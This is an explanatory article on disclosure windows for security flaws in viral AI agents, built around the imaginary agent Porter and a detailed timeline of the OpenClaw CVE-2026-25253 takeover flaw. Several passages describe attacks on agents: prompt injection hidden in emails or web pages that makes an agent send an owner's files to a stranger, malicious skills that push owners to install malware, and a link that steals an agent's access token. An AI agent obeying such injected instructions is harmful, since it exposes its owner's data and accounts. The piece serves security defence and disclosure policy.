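# Disclosing security flaws in AI agents that spread faster than they can be fixed

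## What is a disclosure window, and what is a viral AI agent?

A disclosure window is the time between privately reporting a security flaw and publishing its details. The finder tells the people who can fix the flaw, then keeps the details private until an agreed date or a deadline, commonly 90 days. Researchers call this practice coordinated disclosure. The alternative is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything immediately, whether or not a fix exists.

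An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, act through tools such as a command line, a browser or a mail account. Some agents start as one person's hobby and then go viral, meaning that very many people install them within days. OpenClaw, which spread in early 2026, is the leading example. Disclosure deadlines developed around companies and their products, and a viral agent differs from those products in ways that matter to anyone who runs it.

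### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw for short, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software's security rules should prevent. For example, a button that shows one customer another customer's letters is a vulnerability, while a button that does nothing is only a bug. An exploit is a working method, often a small program, for taking advantage of a vulnerability.

Porter is an imaginary AI agent that one programmer writes in the evenings and gives away. It reads its owner's mail, keeps their calendar and does small jobs on their computer. In March the programmer adds a settings page that opens in a browser, but forgets to make the page check where its commands come from. From then on, any website an owner visits can send commands to Porter, though nobody knows about the flaw.

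In May a student trying out Porter notices the missing check. The student builds a web page that makes Porter open a private file, confirms on a laptop that the trick works, and writes to the programmer in confidence. The disclosure window opens that day, day 0. The programmer replies on day 4 and corrects the source code on day 30. Porter is open source, so anybody can read each change to its code on a public website. On day 33 the programmer releases a new version that owners can install. On day 40 the programmer publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and lists the versions that contain it and the version that fixes it. On day 90 the student publishes a full account, including the trick web page, and the window closes.

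None of these steps repairs a copy of Porter that is already running. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, points out that a flaw is fixed for end users only once they download and install the update. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, defines the patch gap as the time between the release of a fix and its installation by the user. An owner who updates Porter on day 35 has a patch gap of two days. Another owner waits until day 120, a gap of 87 days, and for the last 30 of them anyone could have copied the student's page and used it.

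The disclosure window and the patch gap are timed separately. In an example from Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a company releases its patch on day 47 and the team still publishes the details on day 90. Users have 43 days to install the patch before publication, but would have none if the company needed the full 90 days.

Real flaws have much less complete histories than Porter's. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, started from an older framework that names nine dates in the life of a flaw, including the day it is introduced and the day an organisation puts the fix in place. They searched public records for such dates on 3,758 flaws with evidence of real attacks. Much of that evidence came from known-exploited lists, which catalogue flaws that attackers have used. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps one such list. They could date the disclosure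 for 98% of the flaws and a patch for only 15.7%. They found no record of the day the maker received the report for any of the flaws. The disclosure window starts on that day, so nobody can work out its length from these records. Anyone who argues about how long it should be has to rely on individual cases or on the files of particular research teams.

### When an attacker can learn of it

Secrecy protects Porter's owners only against attackers who have no other way to learn of the flaw. An attacker could find it independently at any time from March onward, and the student can't know whether one found it first. Researchers call it rediscovery when a second party finds a flaw independently. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers used before anyone had disclosed them. The attacks lasted 312 days on average. Silvanovich argues that language models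 have since made rediscovery more likely, because they help both attackers and defenders search code for mistakes.

The corrected code becomes public on day 30. An attacker who compares it with the old code can see that the programmer added a check to the settings page, and can infer what was possible without it. The new version is not released until day 33, so for three days attackers can work out the flaw while owners have no fix to install. Maintainers can close this gap by preparing the fix in private and publishing the code and the new version together.

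But they can't hide the repair itself. Even if a company keeps its source code secret, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the finished program and work backwards to the flaw. That used to take skill and time. Silvanovich now considers "zero patch-to-exploitation time" a reasonable, though imperfect, model of how attackers behave. Under that model, defenders should plan as if an attack were possible as soon as a fix appears.

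Once the advisory is out on day 40, attackers don't even need to make the comparison. The advisory has to tell owners which versions are dangerous and what an intruder could do with them, and attackers can read it too. By day 90 a skilled attacker has little left to learn. The student's full account helps unskilled attackers more, because they can copy a working exploit without understanding it. Analysts track how soon attacks come with a measure called time to exploit, which is the time from a flaw's disclosure, or from its fix, to the first known attack. It is negative when the attack came first.

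### Who takes part

The standard list of roles comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and software makers deal with each other. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* distinguishes the finder of a flaw from the reporter, who notifies the maker, though one person often does both, as the student did. The vendor is whoever creates or maintains the product. In an open-source project that is the maintainer, who decides what goes into the code and releases new versions. The deployer is whoever has to install the fix. In a company this is the IT department, but Porter's deployers are its owners, each with one computer at home. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can check a report, pass it on, and coordinate the work of several makers whose products share a flaw.

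CERT/CC also sets out who does what in each phase, from discovery to deployment. The finder, vendor and coordinator all have work to do in the earlier phases, but only the deployer has work to do in the deployment phase.

Sources define "coordinated" differently. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) calls private dealings between finder and maker "direct disclosure" and uses "coordinated disclosure" when an intermediary is involved. CERT/CC treats the coordinator as optional. Under CERT/CC's wider definition, the student and the programmer practised coordinated disclosure without a third party.

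Finding the right person to report a flaw to can itself be difficult. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting faults in AI products and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know which reporting channels existed or which to use for a given fault, and even fewer knew of coordinators like CERT/CC.

The flaw also needs a public identifier, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same one. This is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2026-25253, and it has a record attached. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations, including software companies, open-source projects and research groups, assign the identifiers, and the one closest to the product gets the first chance. Once such an organisation has made a flaw public under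 an identifier it assigned, it has 72 hours to publish the record, which must name a product and the type or cause of the mistake. It can assign the identifier before any fix exists. The CVE Program does not set or require any particular disclosure policy, so a CVE number does not come with a deadline for disclosure. In Porter's case, the student chose the 90-day window.

### What an agent holds

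*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous AI agent as a software system controlled by a language model. Such an agent keeps a memory between interactions, plans several steps toward a goal, uses outside tools to carry them out, and can act without a person approving each step.

Each of those abilities needs access. To find last year's tax form and email it to an accountant, Porter must be able to read the owner's folders, log in to the mail account and send a message in the owner's name. Because it also works while the owner sleeps, it keeps the passwords and access keys it needs. Phones and browsers isolate programs from one another, so a flaw in a photo viewer may expose some photos but nothing else. People install an agent to work across programs, so whoever takes control of it gets the mail, the files and the passwords together.

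*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a real flaw with this effect. Older versions of OpenClaw accepted a connection address from a web link and connected to it without asking the user. An attacker who obtained the access token that way could take full control of the victim's copy and run programs on the victim's machine. The OpenClaw project concedes that nothing that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default.

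An agent can also go wrong when its code works as written. Li and colleagues use the phrase "lethal trifecta" for a combination of private data, content from untrusted sources and the ability to communicate with or act on outside services. A language model reads instructions and ordinary text in the same way, so a stranger can hide a command in an email or a web page and the agent may carry it out. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It may make a chatbot give an offensive answer, but it can make an agent with all three properties send the owner's files to the stranger. Skills add to the risk. They are add-ons that give the agent instructions or code for a particular task, and they are often written by people the owner has never heard of.

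### Why a hobbyist's viral agent is a hard case

A viral AI agent differs in three ways from the products that disclosure deadlines were made for. People adopt it within days, its maker has no security staff, and its users run their own copies, which the maker cannot update.

OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they like, within four days at the turn of January and February 2026, by the count of Li and colleagues. By late August it had about 388,000, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Some people who star a project never run it, but the figures give an idea of the pace. Suppose that Porter has 1,000 owners on day 0 and 100,000 on day 33, when the repaired version comes out. In those 33 days, 99,000 people have installed a program that the student and the programmer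 already knew was unsafe. Most of a viral product's potential victims install it while the flaw is still secret, whereas nearly everyone at risk from an old and stable product was at risk before the report arrived.

Large software companies employ people year-round to receive reports, test fixes and write advisories. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, was its sole maintainer until January 2026, and the project still had no security response team when outside contributors arrived in large numbers, as Li and colleagues recount. OpenClaw's security policy of February 2026 described the project as "a labor of love" with no budget for paying people who report flaws. The project had by then named one experienced security specialist, so strictly speaking it lacked security staff only in its first weeks, when it grew fastest.

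OpenClaw runs on its users' own devices, according to GitHub, so a maintainer who publishes a new version depends on users to install it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can repair it once, and the fix reaches every user the same day. Browser makers send updates that install themselves. Some people set up their copy of OpenClaw so that anyone on the internet can reach it. Security researchers call such a copy an exposed instance, and attackers can find it by scanning.

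The best long-run figures on how such copies age come from Ollama, a related tool with which people run language models on their own machines. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for a year for exposed copies. For each of five known flaws, they looked at the addresses where the installed version was older than the fix. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% of those addresses ever moved to a repaired version. The true rate is probably higher, because more than a quarter of all the addresses appeared on only one day, and an owner whose address changes is counted as a new one. Ollama is also not an agent, and people who leave a server open to the internet may be worse than average at updating it. Even allowing generously for these limits, the figures make it hard to assume that most owners will install a fix soon after its release.

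Developers also build their own versions of popular open-source agents. Li and colleagues classified more than 50 such derivatives of OpenClaw. People who run a derivative may have to wait for the original project to fix a flaw, and then for the derivative's maintainer to adopt the fix. Willis uses the term "upstream patch gap" for this second delay in chips and their drivers, where a phone maker has to build in the chip maker's fix before any customer can install it.

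A 90-day deadline puts pressure on a company that can fix its product and deliver the fix to customers. Porter's programmer fixed the flaw 57 days before the same deadline, but on day 90 a large share of owners could still have been running the old version while working attack code was public. Does a deadline designed for companies protect the people who run an agent like this?

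## Why do researchers keep a flaw secret and then publish it?

Researchers keep a flaw secret so that the software's maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. They publish it afterwards because makers who expect no publicity have often left flaws unfixed for years. The disclosure window grew out of a dispute that began in the early 1990s between people who wanted to publish every flaw immediately and people who thought publication mainly helped criminals. Both sides made claims about how makers, attackers and users behave, and the deadlines researchers later adopted work only if several of those claims are true.

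### The case for publishing

Schneier (2001) recounts in the security newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that in the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw told the maker privately. From 1988 they could also tell CERT (now CERT/CC), which checked the report, alerted the maker and published the details once a fix existed. Because the details stayed secret until there was a fix, makers had no urgent reason to produce one. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some makers threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

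In 1993 the mailing list Bugtraq gave frustrated researchers a place to post flaws with full technical details, and some added a working exploit. Brian Martin, a security engineer, explained in *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000) that they did so to pressure makers notorious for mishandling private reports.

The main argument for full disclosure is that a maker who can keep a flaw quiet saves money by not fixing it. The maker pays for repairs, while users suffer the break-ins, and makers were not liable for the harm their flaws caused. Publicity gives makers a reason to fix flaws, because customers and journalists start asking questions. Schneier thought researchers had to publish full details. A maker can deny that a flaw exists if the warning is vague, or call it theoretical if the description includes no code. Other people also need the code to check that a fix works.

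Another argument is that users need the information themselves. Schneier cites a flaw that Niels Ferguson, a security researcher, found in Intel's system for encrypting digital video. Ferguson withheld the details for fear of prosecution under American copyright law, and Intel dismissed the break as theoretical, so prospective buyers had to trust either Ferguson or Intel. This argument assumes that users can do something useful before a fix exists, such as choosing another product or switching the program off.

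Supporters also pointed out that attackers may already know about a flaw. Schneier wrote that some flaws had circulated among attackers for months or years before the maker heard of them. In such cases, secrecy keeps the information only from the victims. The strength of this argument depends on how often this happens, and in 2001 neither side had a count.

### The case for restraint

Marcus Ranum, the technology chief of a company that made intrusion-detection software, attacked full disclosure in a speech at the Black Hat security conference in July 2000. Lemos (2000), reporting for the news site ZDNN, quoted him as saying that the practice was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies". A script kiddie is someone who runs attack programs that other people wrote, often without understanding them. Ranum assumed that anybody can download an exploit, even though few people can write one.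 Schneier accepted this, and estimated that the danger grows by orders of magnitude once somebody has turned a flaw into an automatic tool.

In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, pointed to five worms (programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves): Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Researchers had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting every flaw these worms used. The worms used the published techniques, and in some cases even the same file names and identical exploit code. This is good evidence that the people who wrote the worms copied. It doesn't show whether they could have managed without help, and Culp conceded that some people who write worms are quite smart.

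Culp also noted that makers had released fixes well before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and that few users had installed them. This was strong evidence against the claim, made by supporters of full disclosure, that a public exploit frightens users into updating. But the worms also limit Culp's own case, because keeping the flaws secret until a fix was out would not have stopped any of them. Culp therefore had to ask researchers never to publish the working details, even after the fix. Culp argued that users don't need to know how a flaw works, just as someone taking an aspirin doesn't need to know how to cause a headache.

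Ranum disputed the arguments for full disclosure in *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), a column in the magazine *;login:*. Ranum wrote that makers who care about security fix flaws anyway, and that public embarrassment has little effect on the others. Attackers may already know of a flaw, Ranum argued, but usually only a few do, and publication spreads it to the rest much faster than before. Administrators also don't need an exploit to test their own systems, since a tool can simply report that a program is out of date. Ranum doubted that disclosure frightens users into updating, citing a survey by Dan Farmer which found that more than 60% of internet sites ran web servers with documented holes.

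Ranum also suggested in the column that researchers who really wanted to help would warn users two or three weeks before releasing an exploit, name the program and tell people to turn it off. The suggestion is still useful because such a warning gives users something to do even if the maker has no fix.

In a reply quoted by Information Security Magazine, the researcher Chris Wysopal, under the pseudonym Weld Pond, predicted that without full disclosure, worse attackers would replace the script kiddies, ones who could find their own flaws or pay for them. He may be right about who would remain, but this doesn't answer Ranum's point about numbers. Skilled attackers existed either way, and a published exploit added unskilled ones.

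### What the two sides were trying to reduce

Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*, tried to describe the dispute over secrecy and publication in terms both sides could accept. A flawed product has a "window of exposure", Schneier wrote, which lasts until the maker has issued a fix and users have installed it. The danger is low before anyone finds the flaw, and uncertain while only a few people know. It rises when somebody announces the flaw, and rises steeply when somebody publishes an attack tool. It falls as users install the fix, though never to zero. Both sides want to reduce the total danger over time, but those who favour secrecy try to keep the level of danger down, while those who favour publication try to shorten the window.

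Schneier left the graph informal, but a simple version shows what the disagreement is about. Let A(t) be the number of people who can exploit the flaw on day t, and U(t) the number of copies without the fix. The total exposure is the sum of A(t) × U(t) over all days. Suppose Porter, the imaginary agent, has 1,000 copies and all owners install the fix on the day it appears. If five attackers know a secret flaw and the programmer takes 300 days to fix it, the exposure is 5 × 1,000 × 300, or 1.5 million. If publication raises the number of attackers to 500 but forces a fix in ten days, the exposure is 5 million, so secrecy is better. But if 50 attackers knew from the start, the exposure under secrecy would be 15 million, and publication would be better.

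People who accept the goal can favor either secrecy or publication, depending on how many attackers already know about the flaw and how much publicity hurries the maker. The number of copies also matters. Schneier observed in 2001 that an open flaw becomes a bigger problem as the number of systems on the internet grows. For a viral agent, that growth can happen within one disclosure window.

In 2000, Schneier concluded that neither secrecy nor full disclosure solves the problem, and that security has to work even when flaws remain, for example by detecting attacks in progress. A year later, in a reply to Culp, Schneier was more favorable to full disclosure, writing that it had helped much more than it hurt because it had turned an industry that belittled flaws into one that fixed them quickly. Schneier was well placed to compare the industry before and after full disclosure, but gave no measurements.

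### How the deadlines began

By then the two camps agreed on more than their language suggests. Schneier wanted researchers to warn the maker, announce that they would publish in a few weeks, and then do so. But he thought it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use exploits, or to publish flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, that nobody can easily repair. Ranum (2000), in *the network police blotter*, had proposed a code of ethics under which a researcher works with the maker first and, if the maker behaves badly, warns users but keeps the exploitable details from the public. Both schemes begin with a private report and allow for a public warning, which left the question of how long to wait between the two.

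Publishing a flaw after only a short wait could go badly. *Crypto-Gram* (2000) described how eEye, a security company, found a flaw in Microsoft's web server, gave Microsoft a week to acknowledge it, and then released a press release and an attack tool. Microsoft rushed out a fix, but attackers were faster.

Makers complained in such cases that nobody had given them a chance, or that an unwritten rule required some number of days' notice. These complaints led a researcher known as rain forest puppy to write down a rule. *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (rain forest puppy, 2000), announced on Bugtraq in June, was a personal policy that others were free to copy. After receiving more than 400 suggestions, rain forest puppy revised it that October as *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000).

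Under the revised RFPolicy, a maker had five working days to answer a report and then had to send news at least every five working days. The researcher could publish if the maker went silent, but was otherwise expected to allow whatever time the fix needed, "within fair reason". The policy set no final date for a fix, although people sometimes remember it as a five-day deadline. The researcher could also publish everything if the maker alerted the public without giving details, because in rain forest puppy's experience a partial warning only sent other people looking for the flaw. On Bugtraq, rain forest puppy later stressed that the policy was one suggested way of dealing with makers and that nobody had to follow it.

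In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a firmer rule of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. Before then, it had sometimes given makers years. It still told paying subscribers about flaws immediately, and Schneier warned that having an inner circle with early knowledge creates its own problems.

In *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, Christey and Wysopal (2002) then tried to turn such habits into a common procedure. Steve Christey worked at MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE list, and Chris Wysopal had defended full disclosure under the name Weld Pond. They submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. Under the draft, a maker would acknowledge a report within seven days and give regular updates. The draft allowed 30 days between the first notice and release, and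 let researchers publish if the maker did not respond properly. It also proposed a "grace period" after the fix, during which researchers would withhold the details while customers installed it.

The 30-day grace period was controversial and had little evidence behind it. In *Re: it's all about timing*, a message to Bugtraq, Christey (2002) admitted that there were no good statistics on how long makers need. Christey's example was a flaw in zlib, a compression library that many other programs contain. Fixing it meant coordinating with many makers, which surely took more than a day. The authors withdrew the draft from the task force, which deals with technical protocols and did not want to regulate how people behave.

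Later deadlines were longer. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to the makers, began in 2005 but had no fixed deadline until 2010. It then gave makers six months, which it later cut to 120 days. Google's Project Zero began in 2014 with a 90-day deadline. At first the team published as soon as the maker had released a fix. From 2020 it held the details until day 90 even if the fix came early, and in 2021 it adopted a rule known as 90+30. Makers still had 90 days to release a fix. If they met that deadline, the team waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, to give users time to install it.

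*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry norm as 90 days with a possible 30-day extension. In Project Zero's version, the extra 30 days were for users to install the fix and gave the maker no more time to write it. Porter's fix appeared on day 33, so its owners would have had 57 days to install it before the details came out under the 2020 rule, and 30 days under 90+30. If the fix had taken until day 89, the owners would have had one day under the 2020 rule and still 30 under 90+30. The 2020 rule rewards makers who fix early, while 90+30 gives users the same time however slow the maker was. Project Zero has since returned to publishing on day 90 in both cases.

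### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

For years, people usually called this compromise "responsible disclosure". Fisher (2001) reports in *Policing the Virus Defenders* that after the Code Red worm, Russ Cooper, the moderator of the NTBugtraq mailing list, planned a "Responsible Disclosure Forum" to assess each new flaw. Christey and Wysopal defined "responsible" neutrally, as following a formal and repeatable process. But most readers took the word in its ordinary sense, which made a researcher who published early irresponsible by definition, however long the maker had neglected the report.

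In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a flaw in Windows five days after reporting it to Microsoft, and drew heavy criticism. The following month Google's security team, including Ormandy, publicly objected to the disputed term "responsible disclosure". They wrote that software makers used it to justify delaying fixes indefinitely, and that leaving a serious flaw open for so long could itself be irresponsible. They proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing critical flaws in widely used software.

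Days later Microsoft announced that it would say "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" instead. It did not accept Google's deadline, and still wanted researchers to hold back the details until a fix was available, unless attackers were already using the flaw. The new name removed the insult but did not settle who decides the publication date, so organisations that disagree about deadlines can all use it. The name fits poorly when a researcher publishes on day 90 over the maker's protests, which still counts as coordinated disclosure even though the two did not agree on the date.

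### Does publication speed up fixes, attacks or both?

Ashish Arora and colleagues tested the claim about makers in a 2010 study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to see how publishing a flaw changed the chance of a fix. Disclosure made an unfixed flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to be fixed at any given moment. If a flaw had a 1% chance of being fixed each day, for example, the average wait would be 100 days. Raising that chance to 2.5% would cut the average wait to 40 days.

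Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source makers responded faster than closed-source ones. Responses were slower when the disclosure came from somewhere other than CERT/CC, which suggests that it matters who publishes. The disclosed flaws were not chosen at random, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of flaw that people publish early. But the effect is large and in the direction that supporters of full disclosure predicted. Ranum's claim that publicity barely hurts careless makers looks wrong, at least for the average maker in these records.

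The first evidence about attackers came from individual cases. Martin compared the Bugtraq archives with data from Attrition, a website that recorded defaced web pages, and found several cases in which attacks followed the release of exploit code. Because these cases were chosen for fitting that pattern, they can't show how often exploit code is released without attacks following.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham used records of attempted attacks on a population of target organisations to compare fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher. The effect was stronger when many other flaws were coming out, perhaps because defenders were busy. The total volume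 of attacks did not change, but they came earlier, when more systems lacked the fix.

Each camp was therefore right about the effect it cared about, since publication hurries both makers and attackers. Arora and other colleagues had earlier modeled this trade-off mathematically, and Landolt and colleagues treat their model as the standard account. In it, a coordinator decides how long to withhold a flaw, and the maker, knowing the deadline, decides when to release a fix. If the coordinator publishes at once, users are exposed while the maker is still working. If the coordinator never publishes, the maker has little reason to hurry. The best deadline lies between these extremes, long enough for the maker to write a fix and short enough to hurt a maker who delays. The model gives no general reason to choose 45, 90 or 120 days, because the best length depends on how fast a particular maker can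 work and how soon attackers find the flaw.

### What a deadline assumes

All these rules assume that the researcher can reach a maker who is able to fix the flaw. That was already doubtful in 2000, when RFPolicy advised researchers who could find no contact to write to five likely addresses, such as security@ and support@, whether or not the addresses existed. Christey and Wysopal counted anyone who maintains software as a vendor, even someone who gives it away, and asked every vendor to have at least one person responsible for handling reports. They also acknowledged that some vendors lack the skill to understand a flaw. A deadline puts a maker's reputation and sales at risk, but it can't give the maker that skill, and the programmer behind Porter has no sales to lose.

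A flaw may affect several AI products at once, which complicates disclosure. When researchers asked Longpre and colleagues where to report such flaws, the answer was often to report separately to several organisations, whose forms had between seven and 53 fields. If one recipient fixes the flaw on day 10 and another needs until day 80, attackers can learn from the early fix what to look for in the product that is still vulnerable.

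Researchers who set a deadline also assume that few other people will find the same flaw before it passes. Landolt and colleagues express this as two conditions: attackers do not yet know of the flaw, and the maker can fix it before somebody else discovers it. Estimates of how often such rediscovery happens differ widely.

Once the fix is out, the compromise depends on attackers needing time to turn it into an exploit. Culp assumed that a maker could describe the affected products and the possible damage without putting users at risk. That is less plausible now that attackers can turn a fix into an exploit in hours instead of days or weeks, as Landolt and colleagues report.

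Finally, users have to install the fix, and writers in 2000 and 2001 already knew that many would not. Schneier cited a series of credit card thefts in early 2000 that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server a year and a half after Microsoft had released the fix. Christey and Wysopal added that Code Red and Nimda succeeded largely because machines were running network services their owners didn't need. Switching those services off would have worked as well as an update, and the owners could have done it before any fix existed.

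The damage from a flaw depends on both how long attackers need to build an exploit and how quickly users update. In the model of Landolt and colleagues, the share of protected users grows by a constant amount ρ each round after a fix, until it reaches 100%. An attack does damage d × (1 − the protected share) per round, where d is the damage when nobody is protected. Suppose a round is one day and 1% of Porter's owners install the fix each day. If attackers can strike on the day the fix appears and keep attacking until everyone has updated, the total damage is about 50d. If they need 30 days to build an exploit, the total falls to about 25d.

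A 30-day delay therefore halves the damage if owners update at that rate, but the record of exposed Ollama servers gives little reason to expect that they will. If most owners never update, waiting an extra month to publish only postpones the attacks on them.

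## What happened to OpenClaw in its first weeks?

In the last week of January 2026, OpenClaw grew from a hobby project into a program with at least 300,000 users, by one estimate. That week, two security companies reported the same serious flaw in it, and strangers began probing the copies they could reach over the internet. The project released a fix three and a half days after one of the companies reported it. Later accounts often get the dates wrong, and some confuse this flaw with attacks that did not use it.

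### One program, three names

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, called his agent a weekend project. It began as "WhatsApp Relay", and *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) dates its release as Clawdbot to November 2025. The name was a pun on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and the project became Moltbot on 27 January, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. It was renamed OpenClaw on 29 or 30 January, depending on the source.

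The renaming also caused security problems. Cruz writes in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that strangers seized Steinberger's GitHub and X accounts within seconds while he was changing the names, though he soon got them back. Lookalike websites and a cloned code repository appeared within days. An owner who heard about an urgent update that week could easily have found an impostor's download first.

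OX Security estimated in *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* that the agent, then called Moltbot, had 300,000 to 400,000 users. It inferred this from about 98,000 GitHub stars and more than 350,000 downloads from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The estimate is probably too high, because people who reinstall or update a program download it again. But even 100,000 users would have been a lot for software whose author warned, in a post that Cruz reproduces, "Most non-techies should not install this."

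OX also sent Steinberger a vulnerability report. He replied, "This is a tech preview. A hobby." He invited OX to send a fix if it wanted to help, and said he would be happy to look into vulnerabilities once the software was ready for production or commercial use. He gave no date for that, although OX estimated that hundreds of thousands of people were already using the program.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who published several attacks on the agent and its skill marketplace that week, had a better experience. He told 404 Media, in *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, that Steinberger took the reports seriously and started pushing fixes immediately. O'Reilly had written some of the fixes himself. The two accounts are compatible if Steinberger was willing to work with people who brought code but less willing to work with those who brought only a report. That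 would be understandable for someone working for free, but it would mean that people who report a flaw may also have to fix it.

Some people who found flaws never tried to report them privately. OX saw tens of security problems that users had posted on the public issue page, although the project's security policy asked for private reports. The maintainers had no time to fix those flaws before attackers could read about them.

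### Three and a half days from report to release

CVE-2026-25253, the flaw described earlier, let an attacker use a web link to steal the access token from an older version of OpenClaw and take over the victim's copy. It also worked on copies that accepted connections only from their own machine, because the attacker could connect through the victim's browser. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of the advisory, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10.

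Ethiack, a security company, found the flaw with an AI tester called Hackian. The company set up its own copy of the agent and let Hackian attack it from the outside, without access to the source code. Branquinho (2026) gives the timeline in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*, where RCE stands for remote code execution, or running commands on someone else's computer. Hackian started at 13:21 UTC on 26 January and confirmed the flaw at 15:05. Ethiack reported it to the maintainers at 18:02.

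The maintainers asked Ethiack for a pull request, a proposed code change that they could accept or reject. Ethiack opened one at 17:12 on 27 January, and the fix reached the main code at 21:32 on 28 January, about 51 hours after the report. Many large companies would take weeks. It helped that Ethiack had supplied the repair, in line with Steinberger's answer to OX.

At that point owners still had no new version to install. The best evidence for the release date is the update feed for OpenClaw's Mac app (OpenClaw, 2026), which dates version 2026.1.29 to 05:24 UTC on 30 January. That was almost 32 hours after the fix reached the main code and 83 hours after Ethiack's report. Anyone who read the code changes in those 32 hours could have worked out the flaw, as in the example of the imaginary agent Porter. Pull requests to open-source projects are usually public too. If this one was, attackers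 could have seen the proposed fix about 60 hours before the release.

Techzine gives the release date as 29 January, which matches the version number. The feed's timestamp is 05:24 UTC on 30 January, which was still the evening of the 29th in California, so time zones may explain the difference. The feed also covers only the Mac app, and the npm package could have come out some hours earlier. The previous version in the feed is from 25 January, so Mac users who installed the standard release during the busiest days of the craze installed the flaw too.

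The release notes in the feed list dozens of changes, six of them labelled "Security", but none mentions this flaw. Leaving it out may have avoided drawing attackers to it, but it also left owners who read the notes with no particular reason to update that day.

### When the attack became public

On 1 February, depthfirst published *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), the first full explanation of the flaw with a firm date. It gave enough detail for a skilled reader to build an attack. MITRE published the official record, *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), at 22:34 UTC the same day, and GitHub's advisory database added the flaw a day later.

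Ethiack's own account is dated earlier, 29 January, and links to complete exploit code. But the text was edited after that date. It has an added note about a new CVE and uses the name OpenClaw throughout, although its web address still has the old name. The link to the code may also have been added later, so the page doesn't prove that the code was public on 29 January.

A post on X is better evidence that something was public by then. The CVE record links to the post, and the number in the post's address encodes when it was created, 16:38 UTC on 29 January. The US National Vulnerability Database labelled the post "Exploit", according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a copy of the record with additions from other databases. So somebody was probably showing the attack in public almost 13 hours before the Mac release. We can't tell from the label how much of the method the post revealed.

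Some later accounts date these events too late. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* credits depthfirst with the discovery but gives a news article of 3 February as the first public disclosure. The CVE record and depthfirst's explanation had been public for two days by then.

depthfirst had found the flaw independently. Its automated system read the source code and flagged the dangerous pattern, and one of its researchers combined this with a second flaw to build the full attack. After reporting it, the researcher learned that another person had reported the same bug. That was very probably Ethiack, though depthfirst gives no name. It doesn't give the date of its own report either, so we can't measure the gap between the two discoveries. They were probably only days apart.

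This was a quick rediscovery of a flaw in a popular product. Two automated testers found the same mistake, one working from the outside and the other from the code. An attacker with similar tools could have found it too, though there is no evidence that one did. When two parties find a flaw this close together, neither can keep it secret alone. Even if Ethiack had wanted to wait 90 days, depthfirst could still have published on 1 February.

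### Did anyone attack through this flaw?

The tracker Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck added the flaw to its known-exploited list on 19 February. An entry on that list normally means that someone has evidence of real attacks. The tracker also lists 11 public code repositories connected with the flaw and classes four of them as working exploits.

In this case the evidence may be weak. On the same day, Cheek (2026) reported for the security company Flare, in *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*, that criminals were exploiting the agent through several routes, including CVE-2026-25253. VulnCheck may have relied on that article, though nothing confirms this. But Cheek's account of individual campaigns lists the CVE under ClawHavoc, in which attackers used malicious skills to tell owners to run commands that installed malware.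 This kind of attack does not use the flaw that Ethiack reported, and it works just as well on a copy with the latest fixes.

CISA assessed the flaw on 3 February and marked its exploitation status as "poc", for proof of concept, meaning that exploit code was public but the agency had no evidence of attacks. The GCVE copy, which includes data from October, still shows that assessment, but CISA may never have revisited it.

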